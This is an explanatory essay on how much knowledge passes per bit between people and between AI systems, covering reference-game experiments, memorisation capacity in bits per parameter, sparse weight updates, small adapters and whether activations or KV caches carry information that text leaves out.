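Teaching a rule in words can take far fewer bits than teaching it by examples. Suppose that mushrooms vary in eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the gills are white, and that exactly one feature decides which mushrooms are poisonous. Any of the eight features could matter, and either of its values could be the dangerous one, so there are 16 possible rules. A sentence such as "the ones with white gills are poisonous" identifies the rule with 4 bits. A teacher who instead describes random mushrooms and labels each as safe or poisonous uses nine binary digits per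 mushroom, and after seven mushrooms the learner can identify the rule about nine times in ten. Those 63 digits convey just under 4 bits about the rule. The learner can't predict the 56 digits that describe the mushrooms, but without the labels those digits give no information about which ones are poisonous. The sentence works only for a learner who knows what gills are.

The amount of knowledge conveyed per bit therefore varies enormously, even between two messages that the same two people exchange. This is evidence against the premise that knowledge grows in proportion to bits.

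However, the mathematician could use the 4-bit hint only because of years of study. Ten years at 40 hours a week, with 10 bits arriving every second, would come to about 720 million bits. That study also helps the mathematician use every later hint, so it would be wrong to count all of it toward this one. But a comparison that counts only the 4 bits leaves out a large amount of earlier learning, much of which came through the same slow channel of speech and reading.

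### Descriptions that shrink

People can also build a small shared prior during a single conversation. Psychologists study this with a game in which one player, the director, describes odd shapes so that the other, the matcher, can identify them. The players go through the same shapes several times.

At Stanford University, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of students with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangram figures, silhouettes made from seven simple pieces. One partner, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round, the director called it "the ice skater".

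On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate overall was only 2%. Over all six rounds, the two speakers together used 17 words for each figure they placed, so the shorter later descriptions soon made up for the long first ones.

Identifying one figure out of 12 takes at most 3.6 bits, less than Hinton's 6 bits for a single word, so even the final descriptions used far more bits than necessary. The pair used most of the extra words in the first round to agree on how to see each figure, and after that a short label was enough.

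Directors also used fewer words as each round went on, since fewer figures were left to confuse with the next one. The decline was 4.6 words per position in the first round but only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs see this as evidence against general theories of information, which they take to predict the same decline in every round because the number of figures remaining at each position is the same. The result does show that description length doesn't depend only on how many alternatives remain. It is weaker evidence against Shannon's theory, which sets a minimum length, because these speakers' descriptions were all well above that minimum.

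In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) repeated the game online with typed messages and analysed 83 pairs. Each pair played 72 trials, six for each of 12 figures, and after every trial both players saw whether the matcher had chosen correctly. Descriptions again grew shorter, and the share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first pass through the figures to 4% in the last.

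The shortening came from more than practice. Directors cut a figure's description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake, and the difference appeared when that figure came up again rather than on whichever trial came next. They seem to have kept track of which labels this partner had understood.

Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure. Pairs tended to keep words the director had at first used for only one figure, which makes sense because a word that fits several figures doesn't tell them apart. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use at the end 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random. Hawkins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which labels failed to carry over to a new partner. Someone who joins the game late wouldn't know that "martini" refers to a shape like an upside-down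 martini glass in a wire stand.

These games show that a pair can shorten their references to something to about a fifth of their original length in less than half an hour. They show less about knowledge transfer, because the matcher can see the shape the whole time and learns only that it is the one the director means.

### Why useful words have several meanings

Languages depend on shared priors too. The English word "run" can refer to a jog, a score in baseball or a hole in a pair of tights. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue that this sort of ambiguity is a sign that language is well designed for communication. The linguist Noam Chomsky has cited it as a sign of the opposite.

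Their argument uses conditional entropy again, with *M* for the speaker's meaning and *C* for the context. If the context gives any information about the meaning, H(*M*|*C*) is smaller than H(*M*). An efficient language supplies only H(*M*|*C*) and leaves the rest to the context. For example, choosing among eight equally likely meanings of a word takes 3 bits. If the conversation is about baseball and only one of those meanings fits, the speaker doesn't have to supply any of the 3 bits. The word is clear to the listener even though it is ambiguous when studied by itself.

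According to Juba and colleagues, avoiding ambiguity can make messages longer. With a million possible messages, any code that never uses one expression for two meanings needs about 19 bits for at least one message, even when the context has already made that message certain.

Piantadosi and colleagues add that ambiguity lets speakers reuse words that are easy to say and understand. If so, easy words should have more meanings. They tested this on dictionary databases with about 65,000 English word forms, 311,000 German ones and 278,000 Dutch ones. In all three languages, shorter forms had more meanings after controlling for frequency, and more frequent forms had more meanings after controlling for length. Forms made of common sound sequences also had more meanings in German and Dutch. In English that effect was slightly reversed, but not significantly after correcting for the number of tests.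 Among some 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives, all three measures of ease predicted how many senses a word had.

The word counts support the claim about reuse but don't test the argument from context, which, as Piantadosi and colleagues note, predicts only that ambiguity will exist. Frequency is also an awkward measure, because a word with many meanings gets used more for that reason alone. The researchers argue that this would produce a different pattern from the one they found, and the effect of word length doesn't depend on that argument.

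A short message can convey more than its length suggests only if the speaker and listener have nearly the same expectations and are equally good at using the context. When they may not be, people use longer words or messages to be clear. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" for A and B because the letter names are easy to confuse over a bad radio link.

### Copies share more than any two people

Comparing bit rates probably understates how much people convey to each other relative to AI systems that exchange weights. A rate of 10 or even 39 bits per second doesn't account for the years of common experience that let a listener infer so much from each bit. But AI systems can exchange sentences as well as weights, and copies of one model share more background knowledge than any two people do.

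Two colleagues share a language, training and perhaps years in the same office, but each has read things the other hasn't, and their brains differ. Copies of a model have identical weights. Given the same preceding text, they assign the same probability to every possible next token, so α is 1 in the terms of Juba and colleagues, and a message needs no extra bits to allow for misjudging the receiver. A copy could even test a message before sending it, by working out what it would conclude from those words without its other notes, whereas a person can only guess how a colleague will take a remark.

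Copies of an AI model differ in what they have read since they started running. If one has read a long contract and another has read a set of accounts, they need to send each other what they found. Sending this new information takes as many bits between copies as between people. For example, a random password that takes 40 bits to identify takes 40 bits in both cases.

It is less clear how much models use their advantage. Many of them learned to write from human text and people's ratings, so a model may explain things to its own copy as fully as it would to a stranger. Models might learn to be briefer through repeated games like the ones people play with tangrams. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) sets up such a game between a speaker model and a listener model, which both see the same images and the record of all earlier rounds.

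Shared weights can also matter in ways nobody intends. Alex Cloud and colleagues, whose work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, trained a "student" model on number sequences from a "teacher" model that favoured a particular animal. The student tended to pick up the preference, although the numbers never mentioned animals, and the effect seemed to require that both models start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the effect can occur without shared starting weights but is usually much weaker. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison model, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and by 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.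 Coming from the same model no longer gave a consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from its numbers. The models were mostly small, and the students learned by having their weights changed, not by reading a message, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text sent between copies.

Copies of a model have less to tell each other because they share all the knowledge in their weights. H(*X*|*Y*) is zero for anything both can already work out from those weights, so sending it adds nothing. If none of the copies can come up with the right approach to a problem, no hint from one will lead another to it. A cardiologist and an engineer need many more words to understand each other, and some of what each knows, such as the feel of a practised skill, may be impossible to put into words. But each can supply ideas that the other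 would not have reached alone.

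## How much of a weights file is knowledge?

Copies of a model gain nothing by sending each other weights they already have, but a receiver without those weights could gain a great deal. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has a file of 16 trillion bits. Someone listening to speech at 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years to receive that many bits. But only part of the file is knowledge. Researchers have estimated how much by training models on material whose information content they know exactly.

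### Facts about invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, in sentences such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." The researchers drew the details at random from fixed lists, such as 200 birth cities and 300 universities, except for the place of work, which the employer determined. Counting the choice of pronoun, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details carry 47.6 bits.

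After training, they looked at the probability a model gave to the correct details and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". A model that gives the right employer a probability of one half still lacks 1 bit, and one that is certain lacks none. From this they estimated the least number of bits that the weights must hold per parameter:

*R* = *N* (log₂ *N*₀ − *ℓ*₁ + 47.6 − *ℓ*₂) ÷ *P*

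Here *N* is the number of people, *P* the number of parameters, and *N*₀ the 160 million names the researchers could have drawn. The terms *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the average numbers of bits the model lacks about a person's name and about their details, respectively. Even a model that has perfectly learned the facts about a million people can't predict whose biography will come next, so *ℓ*₁ never falls below log₂ of a million. With perfect learning, each person contributes 7.3 bits for the name and 47.6 for the details.

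The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the number of people ranged from 10,000 to 10 million. The best models held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models given at most 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned nearly all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar capacities in other common network designs. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, which shows that they had learned more than the wording.

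At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, but that comparison depends on a rough guess about how many bits of knowledge each word contains.

The figure of two bits per parameter also comes from nearly ideal conditions, in which each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models held about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data had seven parts junk to one part useful text, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the model learned which passages were worth remembering. Ordinary training data is full of junk and of facts that appear only a few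 times, so real models probably hold fewer facts than two bits per parameter would suggest.

### Random strings

A model can give a correct answer without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that saw the value of 2¹⁰⁰ in training. If it later gives the right number, it may have remembered the number or calculated it. They call the first memorisation and the second generalisation, meaning that the model has learned a pattern that also covers cases it never saw.

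To measure memorisation alone, the researchers trained models on strings with no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model predicts a string so well that it could be encoded in 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604. They added up these savings over all strings and kept increasing the number of strings until the total stopped growing. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the total stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings.

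Across the models the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, well above the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. A biography model has to find a fact from a person's name in many different wordings, whereas a model trained on random strings only has to continue a string it has seen exactly. The biography models also needed some capacity for English sentences, and the names and employers in the biographies often took up several tokens.

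Later results vary a lot with the set-up. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string test on a small model and reached 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all its weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small models that learned random labels.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could recall every fact in a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They used tiny one-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The number of facts grew exponentially with the width of the network, but each new name also needed its own row in the table that turns tokens into numbers. In their largest test, that table held 99% of the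 parameters. When they counted every parameter, the total stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all the larger sets of facts.

| Study | What the models had to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people, 1,000 appearances each | 2 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same, 100 appearances each | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, training at 16 bits | 3.5 to 3.6 |
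| Tan and colleagues | random strings, training at 32 bits | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, one token per name | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.8 |

These figures come from particular training runs, so better training might store more. If they hold at a trillion parameters, which is a big extrapolation, the 16-trillion-bit file would contain roughly 1 to 4 trillion bits of memorised material, or 6% to 25% of its length. Hinton's rule of thumb of one bit per connection is at the low end of that range, although he was counting the traffic between copies, not the facts they store.

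### Obscure facts in real models

The measurements above come from small models and artificial data. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested real models with 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the founding year of a museum or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Nobody can work out a founding year by reasoning, and even someone who knows that the museum dates from the last five centuries still needs about 9 bits to identify the year.

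Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size brought roughly the same gain in score. The logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li explains this by the distribution of facts on the web, where a few appear everywhere and a great many appear hardly anywhere, so each step toward more obscure facts takes much more storage.

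The probes don't yield a new figure for bits per parameter, and an estimate of a model's size from its score can easily be wrong by a factor of three. But they support two conclusions from the laboratory work. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use. This suggests that facts take up storage whether or not the model is using them.

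Newer models do as well on reasoning benchmarks as much larger old ones, and one published trend has ability per parameter doubling about every three and a half months. Li also looked for this trend in recall of obscure facts, using 100 models with known release dates, and didn't find it. Any improvement at a given size was about a tenth of what the reasoning trend predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have found ways to fit more skill into the same number of weights, but apparently not a larger number of arbitrary facts.

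### Why counts of facts miss skills

A skill can cover endless cases with a short rule. Someone who can add doesn't need to remember the answer to every sum, so counting memorised sums would miss this ability. The random-string method is designed to exclude skills, and biographies involve hardly any.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built models that run the same layers several times before choosing the next token. These looped models stored about 2 bits per parameter on the biography test, the same as ordinary models, but were much better at tasks that required combining facts. Looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Two weights files can therefore hold the same number of bits of facts but differ greatly in what they let a receiver do.

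A model that has memorised more bits can be less capable. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text. To separate memorised sentences from learned English, they counted as memorisation only what a model predicted better than a larger reference model trained on far more text. Models given little training text memorised its sentences. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less, began to learn general patterns, and predicted new text better. In that range, a model with fewer memorised bits is more useful to receive.

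Basareh and colleagues found something similar within facts. Some of their data sets used relations that run both ways, such as "sibling of", and others used facts that together imply a third, such as a mother's parent being a grandparent. Well-trained networks could learn these with fewer parameters than they needed for random facts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had. So the number of bits needed for a body of knowledge depends on how much structure the learner finds in it.

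Nobody seems to have a comparable count for skills. A weights file also holds the results of a huge amount of computation, which is another reason not to value it by its facts alone.

### Precision and the order of neurons

If the memorised bits take up at most a quarter of the file, something else must account for the rest, and some of that is unnecessary precision. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' weights from 16 bits to 8 after training, and the models lost almost none of their facts, even those that were full to capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, about a third of the original. Morris and colleagues found that training at 32 bits instead of 16 increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

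An 8-bit file thus holds the same facts in half the length. But the 4-bit models lost most of their facts, so the file can't necessarily be shortened further without loss. Rounding may also harm some abilities more than others. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily rounded small models still write rare words that they can no longer define, so someone who judged such a model by its fluency would miss the loss.

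Another source of redundancy is the order of the neurons, the units in a layer. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and take their connections with them, the network computes exactly the same thing. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders (the product of all whole numbers up to 4,096), so the order in which a file happens to list them accounts for

log₂(4,096!) ≈ 4,096 × (12 − 1.443) + 7 ≈ 43,250 bits

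This saving is negligible. If each neuron has 4,096 incoming connections, the layer has 16.8 million weights, which take up 268 million bits. The order of the neurons accounts for about one bit in 6,200.

Training also starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. Two runs on the same text from different starting points produce very different weights but models with nearly the same abilities. A receiver can't predict those differences, so they are information in Shannon's sense. They resemble the file of random bits that took a second to send and didn't let its receiver do anything new. A weights file can therefore be hard to compress and still contain far less knowledge than its length suggests.

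### Weights that the receiver already has

The sender saves the most when the receiver already has an earlier version of the same model. In the notation used for shared priors, *X* is the new file, *Y* is the old one, and the sender needs to convey only H(*X*|*Y*).

Companies face this problem during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. One group of machines adjusts the weights while another runs the model to produce new attempts, so the second group needs a fresh copy every few moments. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed over 99% of the weights in the 32-bit master copy used for training, but only about 0.6% of those in the 16-bit version sent to the other machines.

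The reason is that rounding to 16 bits erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. A typical step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.01 would need about a dozen steps in the same direction before its 16-bit version changed.

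A sender can therefore transmit only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, and the receiver can reconstruct the new version exactly. Hu and colleagues sent messages about 60 to 100 times smaller than the full file. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data needed to update a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, or about 1.1 billion bits. Changes accumulate, however, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which a whole run of reinforcement learning altered 5% to 30% of the weights. The traffic between machines that pool their learning during training is harder to shrink, because almost every weight changes before rounding.

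These savings cost the receiver nothing. The full file has a hundred times as many bits and leaves the receiver with an identical model.

### How few numbers can carry a new ability

Exact copying is still a demanding standard. If the receiver only needs the same new ability, the update can be smaller again.

A common method, the LoRA adapter, keeps the original weights and adds a small set of new numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The smallest adapter for it has one number for each input and one for each output, and adjusts each weight by the product of the numbers for its input and output, multiplied by a fixed constant. Training sets 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

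In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 7.6 billion parameters. In their method, the original weights and some fixed random numbers define a few directions in which the model can change, and training sets only how far to move in each. Training all the model's parameters raised its average score on six sets of problems from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 196 numbers with their method raised it to 53.2%, or 87% of that gain, and training 13 raised it to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take 208 bits, about as many as Hinton estimates for two sentences.

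Their most quoted result is less clear. The text reports that 13 trained numbers raised the model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the paper's table of results lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76% for a smaller one. By the table's figures, the gain was about four points, not fifteen. The six-set average is a better guide to the effect.

An update of 208 bits can't contain much mathematics. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that only its style had to change, for example to give longer answers with more working. This would also explain why larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and why Meta's Llama models, which may have seen less material of this kind, needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. The update, like the colleague's hint to use induction, selects something the receiver can already do.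 It would be useless to a receiver without the same original weights and the same random numbers. The study covers only mathematics, so its results may not apply to other abilities.

### How much the training signal contains

A second reason such small updates can work, according to the same researchers, is that reinforcement learning supplies little information. For each problem, the model writes several answers and a program marks each one right or wrong. Because the model wrote the answers itself, only the marks give it new information about the task, at most 1 bit each. If the model writes *k* answers to a problem, training gains at most *k* bits from it.

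The GSM8K runs used about 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the set. At one bit per mark, the marks supplied at most 90,000 bits, while the 13 numbers could hold only 208 bits.

*LoRA Without Regret*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, uses the same reasoning. In one experiment, the company's researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to hold those bits. As the researchers expected, training such adapters worked as well as full training. The researchers also estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gained at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million marked attempts. They call it wasteful to use "a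 terabit of weights" for updates from so little data.

The limit of 1 bit per attempt applies to the common form of reinforcement learning, in which the only new signal is a mark at the end. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model could learn more from each attempt with other methods, such as training it to predict what it observes. A model can also learn less than 1 bit per attempt. If it always fails, it gets the same mark every time and learns nothing.

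Supervised training is different because the model sees correct answers that someone else wrote, and each word can provide new information. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance on mathematics. They think this is because the model can't distinguish the features of a sample answer that matter, so it has to learn the wording along with the method.

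For arbitrary facts, however, supervised training works and reinforcement learning does not. Tan and colleagues hid secret numbers in the training data for a small adapter. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none. A model will almost never guess an eight-digit number correctly, so it gets no reward that would teach it the answer. An update can be tiny when it only brings out something the model could already do, but facts the model can't guess need their full number of bits.

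### Sending a million biographies

Suppose two AI systems start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and one then learns a million new biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. At 47.6 bits per biography, the details come to 47.6 million bits. If that system sends a copy of its whole model at 16 bits per parameter, it transmits 112 billion bits, about 2,350 times as many.

The sender has better options:

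| What the sender transmits | Bits | Multiple of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| the details alone, perfectly packed | 47.6 million | 1 |
| an adapter with 40 million parameters | 640 million | 13 |
| the biographies as plain text | 2.7 billion | 56 |
| the whole model | 112 billion | 2,350 |

The adapter's size comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that adapters store 2 to 3.4 bits of random strings per trained parameter. They estimate that an adapter with 40 million parameters, a common size for a model this large, could hold at least 80 million bits. That should be enough for the biographies and the names, if an adapter stores facts about as well as random strings. The text figure assumes 333 characters per biography, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's example, at 8 bits per character.

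All of these files give the receiver the same facts, but their sizes in bits differ by a factor of more than two thousand. The text is smaller than the model, but the receiver would still have to learn it or look things up in it. The whole model would be much more useful to a receiver that didn't already have the original 7 billion weights.

At 39 bits per second, a person would need about 14 days of speech without a break to tell another person the same 47.6 million bits of facts. This is optimistic, because it assumes a code in which every syllable conveys the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's example biography has 54 words, which take about 20 seconds to say at 160 words a minute, so a million such biographies would take nearly eight months.

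The listener's background knowledge can't shorten this much. The figure of 47.6 bits is for two people who already know the lists of cities, universities and employers. The details are random, so nothing else the listener knows would help to guess them. The slowness of speech therefore limits how fast people can share arbitrary facts.

The example also gives a value for knowledge per bit, the second factor in the formula for the machines' true advantage. A link that carries 10 trillion bits per second is about 256 billion times as fast as speech. Copying the whole model conveys only 1/2,350 as much knowledge per bit as perfectly packed speech, so the true advantage is about 109 million. Copying the model takes 11 milliseconds, while conveying the same knowledge in perfectly packed speech takes 14 days.

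## Do a model's activations contain information that its text leaves out?

AI agents that work together with fixed weights have no weight changes to exchange, but they could send each other activations instead of text. Advocates of this latent communication argue that a model computes far more than it writes down. Activations are much larger than text, but their size only measures capacity, and a receiver with the same weights can often compute the activations itself.

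### The case for sending activations

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, according to *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026). *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods of latent communication, compares the 15 to 17 bits of a token with a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer produces for one token. In large models this list has 4,096 numbers or more. Liu puts its raw capacity at over 40,000 bits, but 4,096 numbers at the survey's assumed 32 bits each would come to 131,072 bits. By either figure, a hidden state is thousands of times as large as a token.

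In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a 64-token message can carry at most about 1,101 bits, however much information the hidden states behind it contain. Their method sends the 64 hidden states instead. If each state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, together they would take up about 4.2 million bits.

Picking a token discards the probabilities that the model computed for all the possible tokens. Suppose that a model reading a patient's notes gives "anaemia" a probability of 55% and "cancer" 40%, and then writes "anaemia". The receiver would see the same word if the probability had been 99%, so it doesn't learn about the alternative or the sender's uncertainty. Liu adds that the token leaves out how much weight the model gave to different parts of what it had read.

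A sender can put its doubts into words, though, by writing "probably anaemia, but rule out cancer". Liu accepts that longer messages carry more bits, and attributes the missing information to limits on message length and choices about what to write. This is a weaker claim than saying that language cannot express that information.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that think without picking tokens. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input for a number of steps, then hands its KV cache to the next agent. The researchers calculate that one such step can be 235.7, 377.1 or 471.4 times as efficient as a token of text, depending on the size of the model.

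The calculation assumes that a hidden state of *d* numbers combines *d* independent meanings, each of which is present, absent or present in negated form. There are then 3ᵈ possible states, and matching one of them in text takes at least

*d* log₂ 3 ÷ log₂ *V*

tokens, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. For *d* = 4,096 that is about 6,490 bits divided by 17.2, or 377. From the same assumption, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, derive a similar advantage for KV caches.

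This formula counts every possible state, but a model reading real text may produce only a tiny share of them. By the same method, a file of a million zeros would count as a million bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses a comparable formula but states the condition that every combination of numbers can occur. It adds that the information an agent gets in practice depends on how well the sender encodes it and how well the agent can use the result.

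Text also carries much less information than it could. In one setting of *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, a memory needed 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens at 17 bits per token. Yet the most compact notes in ordinary language that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each item it had to remember. A terser code took about 10.5 tokens per item, but the model misread it more often.

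Still, it is possible to deliberately pack a lot of text into a vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits have room for about 1,931 tokens, and that the researchers fit 1,568 into one vector. This doesn't show how much of that capacity a model's ordinary activations use.

### Why a copy learns nothing from the cache of a text it has

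With its weights fixed, a model computes its KV cache from the tokens it reads and nothing else. The entries for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, because the model looks only backwards. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this layer by layer. At the first layer, an entry depends only on which token it is and where it stands. Each later layer works only from the results of the layer before, so later tokens can't change earlier entries at any depth. A copy of the model that reads the same tokens therefore arrives at the same numbers, and

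H(cache | tokens, weights) = 0

Magarshak (2026) states in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* that the KV cache contains no information beyond what is in the tokens.

Zou and colleagues rely on the same fact. To show that their agents lose no information by passing caches, they prove that a receiver behaves exactly as if it had read the sender's inputs itself, because the same model produced the cache from the same inputs. Their proof also implies that a copy which already has those inputs gains no information from the cache. This includes the steps that agents take without writing tokens. Those steps involve no random choices, so a copy with the same prompt could repeat them and reach the same states.

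The size of such a cache is easy to work out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model whose dimensions Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, list. It has 28 layers, and for every token each layer stores a key of 256 numbers and a value of 256 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that makes

28 × 2 × 256 × 16 = 229,376 bits per token

A token takes about 17 bits, so its cache entry is roughly 13,000 times as large. If two copies of a model have both read the same 1,000-token report, one could send the other its 229-million-bit cache of the report without giving it any new information.

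Magarshak's example is larger, at about 21 million bits of cache per token for a model with some 70 billion parameters. He estimates that each token adds only 3.3 to 4.3 bits of new information, because a good model can predict much of what comes next. The estimate uses perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain as it is on average about the next token. He puts perplexity at 10 to 20 for fluent English, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits and log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. Magarshak concludes that caches could be compressed enormously, but a scheme that reached his limit would in effect send the text in compressed form and leave the receiver to recompute the cache.

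Kuang and colleagues describe the cache as richer than the text. Their system scores a model's reasoning by reading the cache the model built up while writing, and their comparison system rereads the whole text. A system with the full text and the same weights could rebuild that cache, so any advantage must come from saving computation or using it better. Scoring from the cache does take far less computation.

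The cache doesn't lose any of the text either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost any setting of the weights, different prompts lead to different hidden states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and never found two prompts with the same state. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the hidden states of one layer. It works through the text position by position, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. Someone who has the weights can therefore convert text to hidden states and back.

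*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the full list of probabilities for the next token, which a model throws away when it picks one token. If the proof holds, the list identifies everything the model has read, so it contains much more information than the token. But a copy of the model that has read the same text can compute the whole list, including the 40% for "cancer".

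The proof treats a model's numbers as exact, but real computers round them. One hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, which is too few to distinguish all possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens. Models may reach a limit earlier. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in a model with about a billion parameters, at points up to 1,024 tokens into a text. In each layer, the estimate rose as the model read more and then levelled off. A KV cache can hold more than a single hidden state because it gains new entries with every token.

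Rounding also affects the main argument. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) notes that the tokens determine the cache only if the model is fixed and the software gives the same result every time. Two machines that round differently will produce slightly different caches. Those differences are technically information, like the random traces in a weights file, but the receiver learns nothing about the text from them.

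### What a cache can carry that a message does not

The counter-argument works only if the receiver has the same tokens, and often it doesn't. An agent may read a long document and send a short message about it. For two copies with identical weights, the most that the cache can add to the message is

H(sender's tokens | receiver's tokens, message)

If the sender has read a 10,000-token contract and replies with 200 tokens, the reply carries at most about 3,400 bits. The cache can carry up to 17 bits per token of the contract, or 170,000 bits, though 33,000 to 43,000 is more realistic at Magarshak's rate. Either figure is many times what the reply carries, but a tiny fraction of the 2.3 billion bits that the cache would take up in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

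The sender could convey all of this by forwarding the contract instead. The file would be about 13,000 times smaller than the cache and give a copy the same information. The cache only saves the receiver the time it would take to read the contract.

Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a model a passage and another copy the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out. The second copy could often answer the question once it had access to the first copy's cache, so the cache contained the missing fact. The answer is at most four words long, so it is probably worth no more than about 100 bits. The cache for a prompt of the maximum length, 256 tokens, is 59 million bits, so less than one bit in every 500,000 was useful.

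A sender may also have text that it wrote only for itself. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short conclusion, and they pick those tokens partly at random, so a copy that has only the question can't reproduce them. The cache preserves all of this reasoning, including abandoned approaches and why the model abandoned them, which might save another agent from repeating a mistake. This is probably the advocates' strongest case, although some of those bits only record a choice between equivalent wordings.

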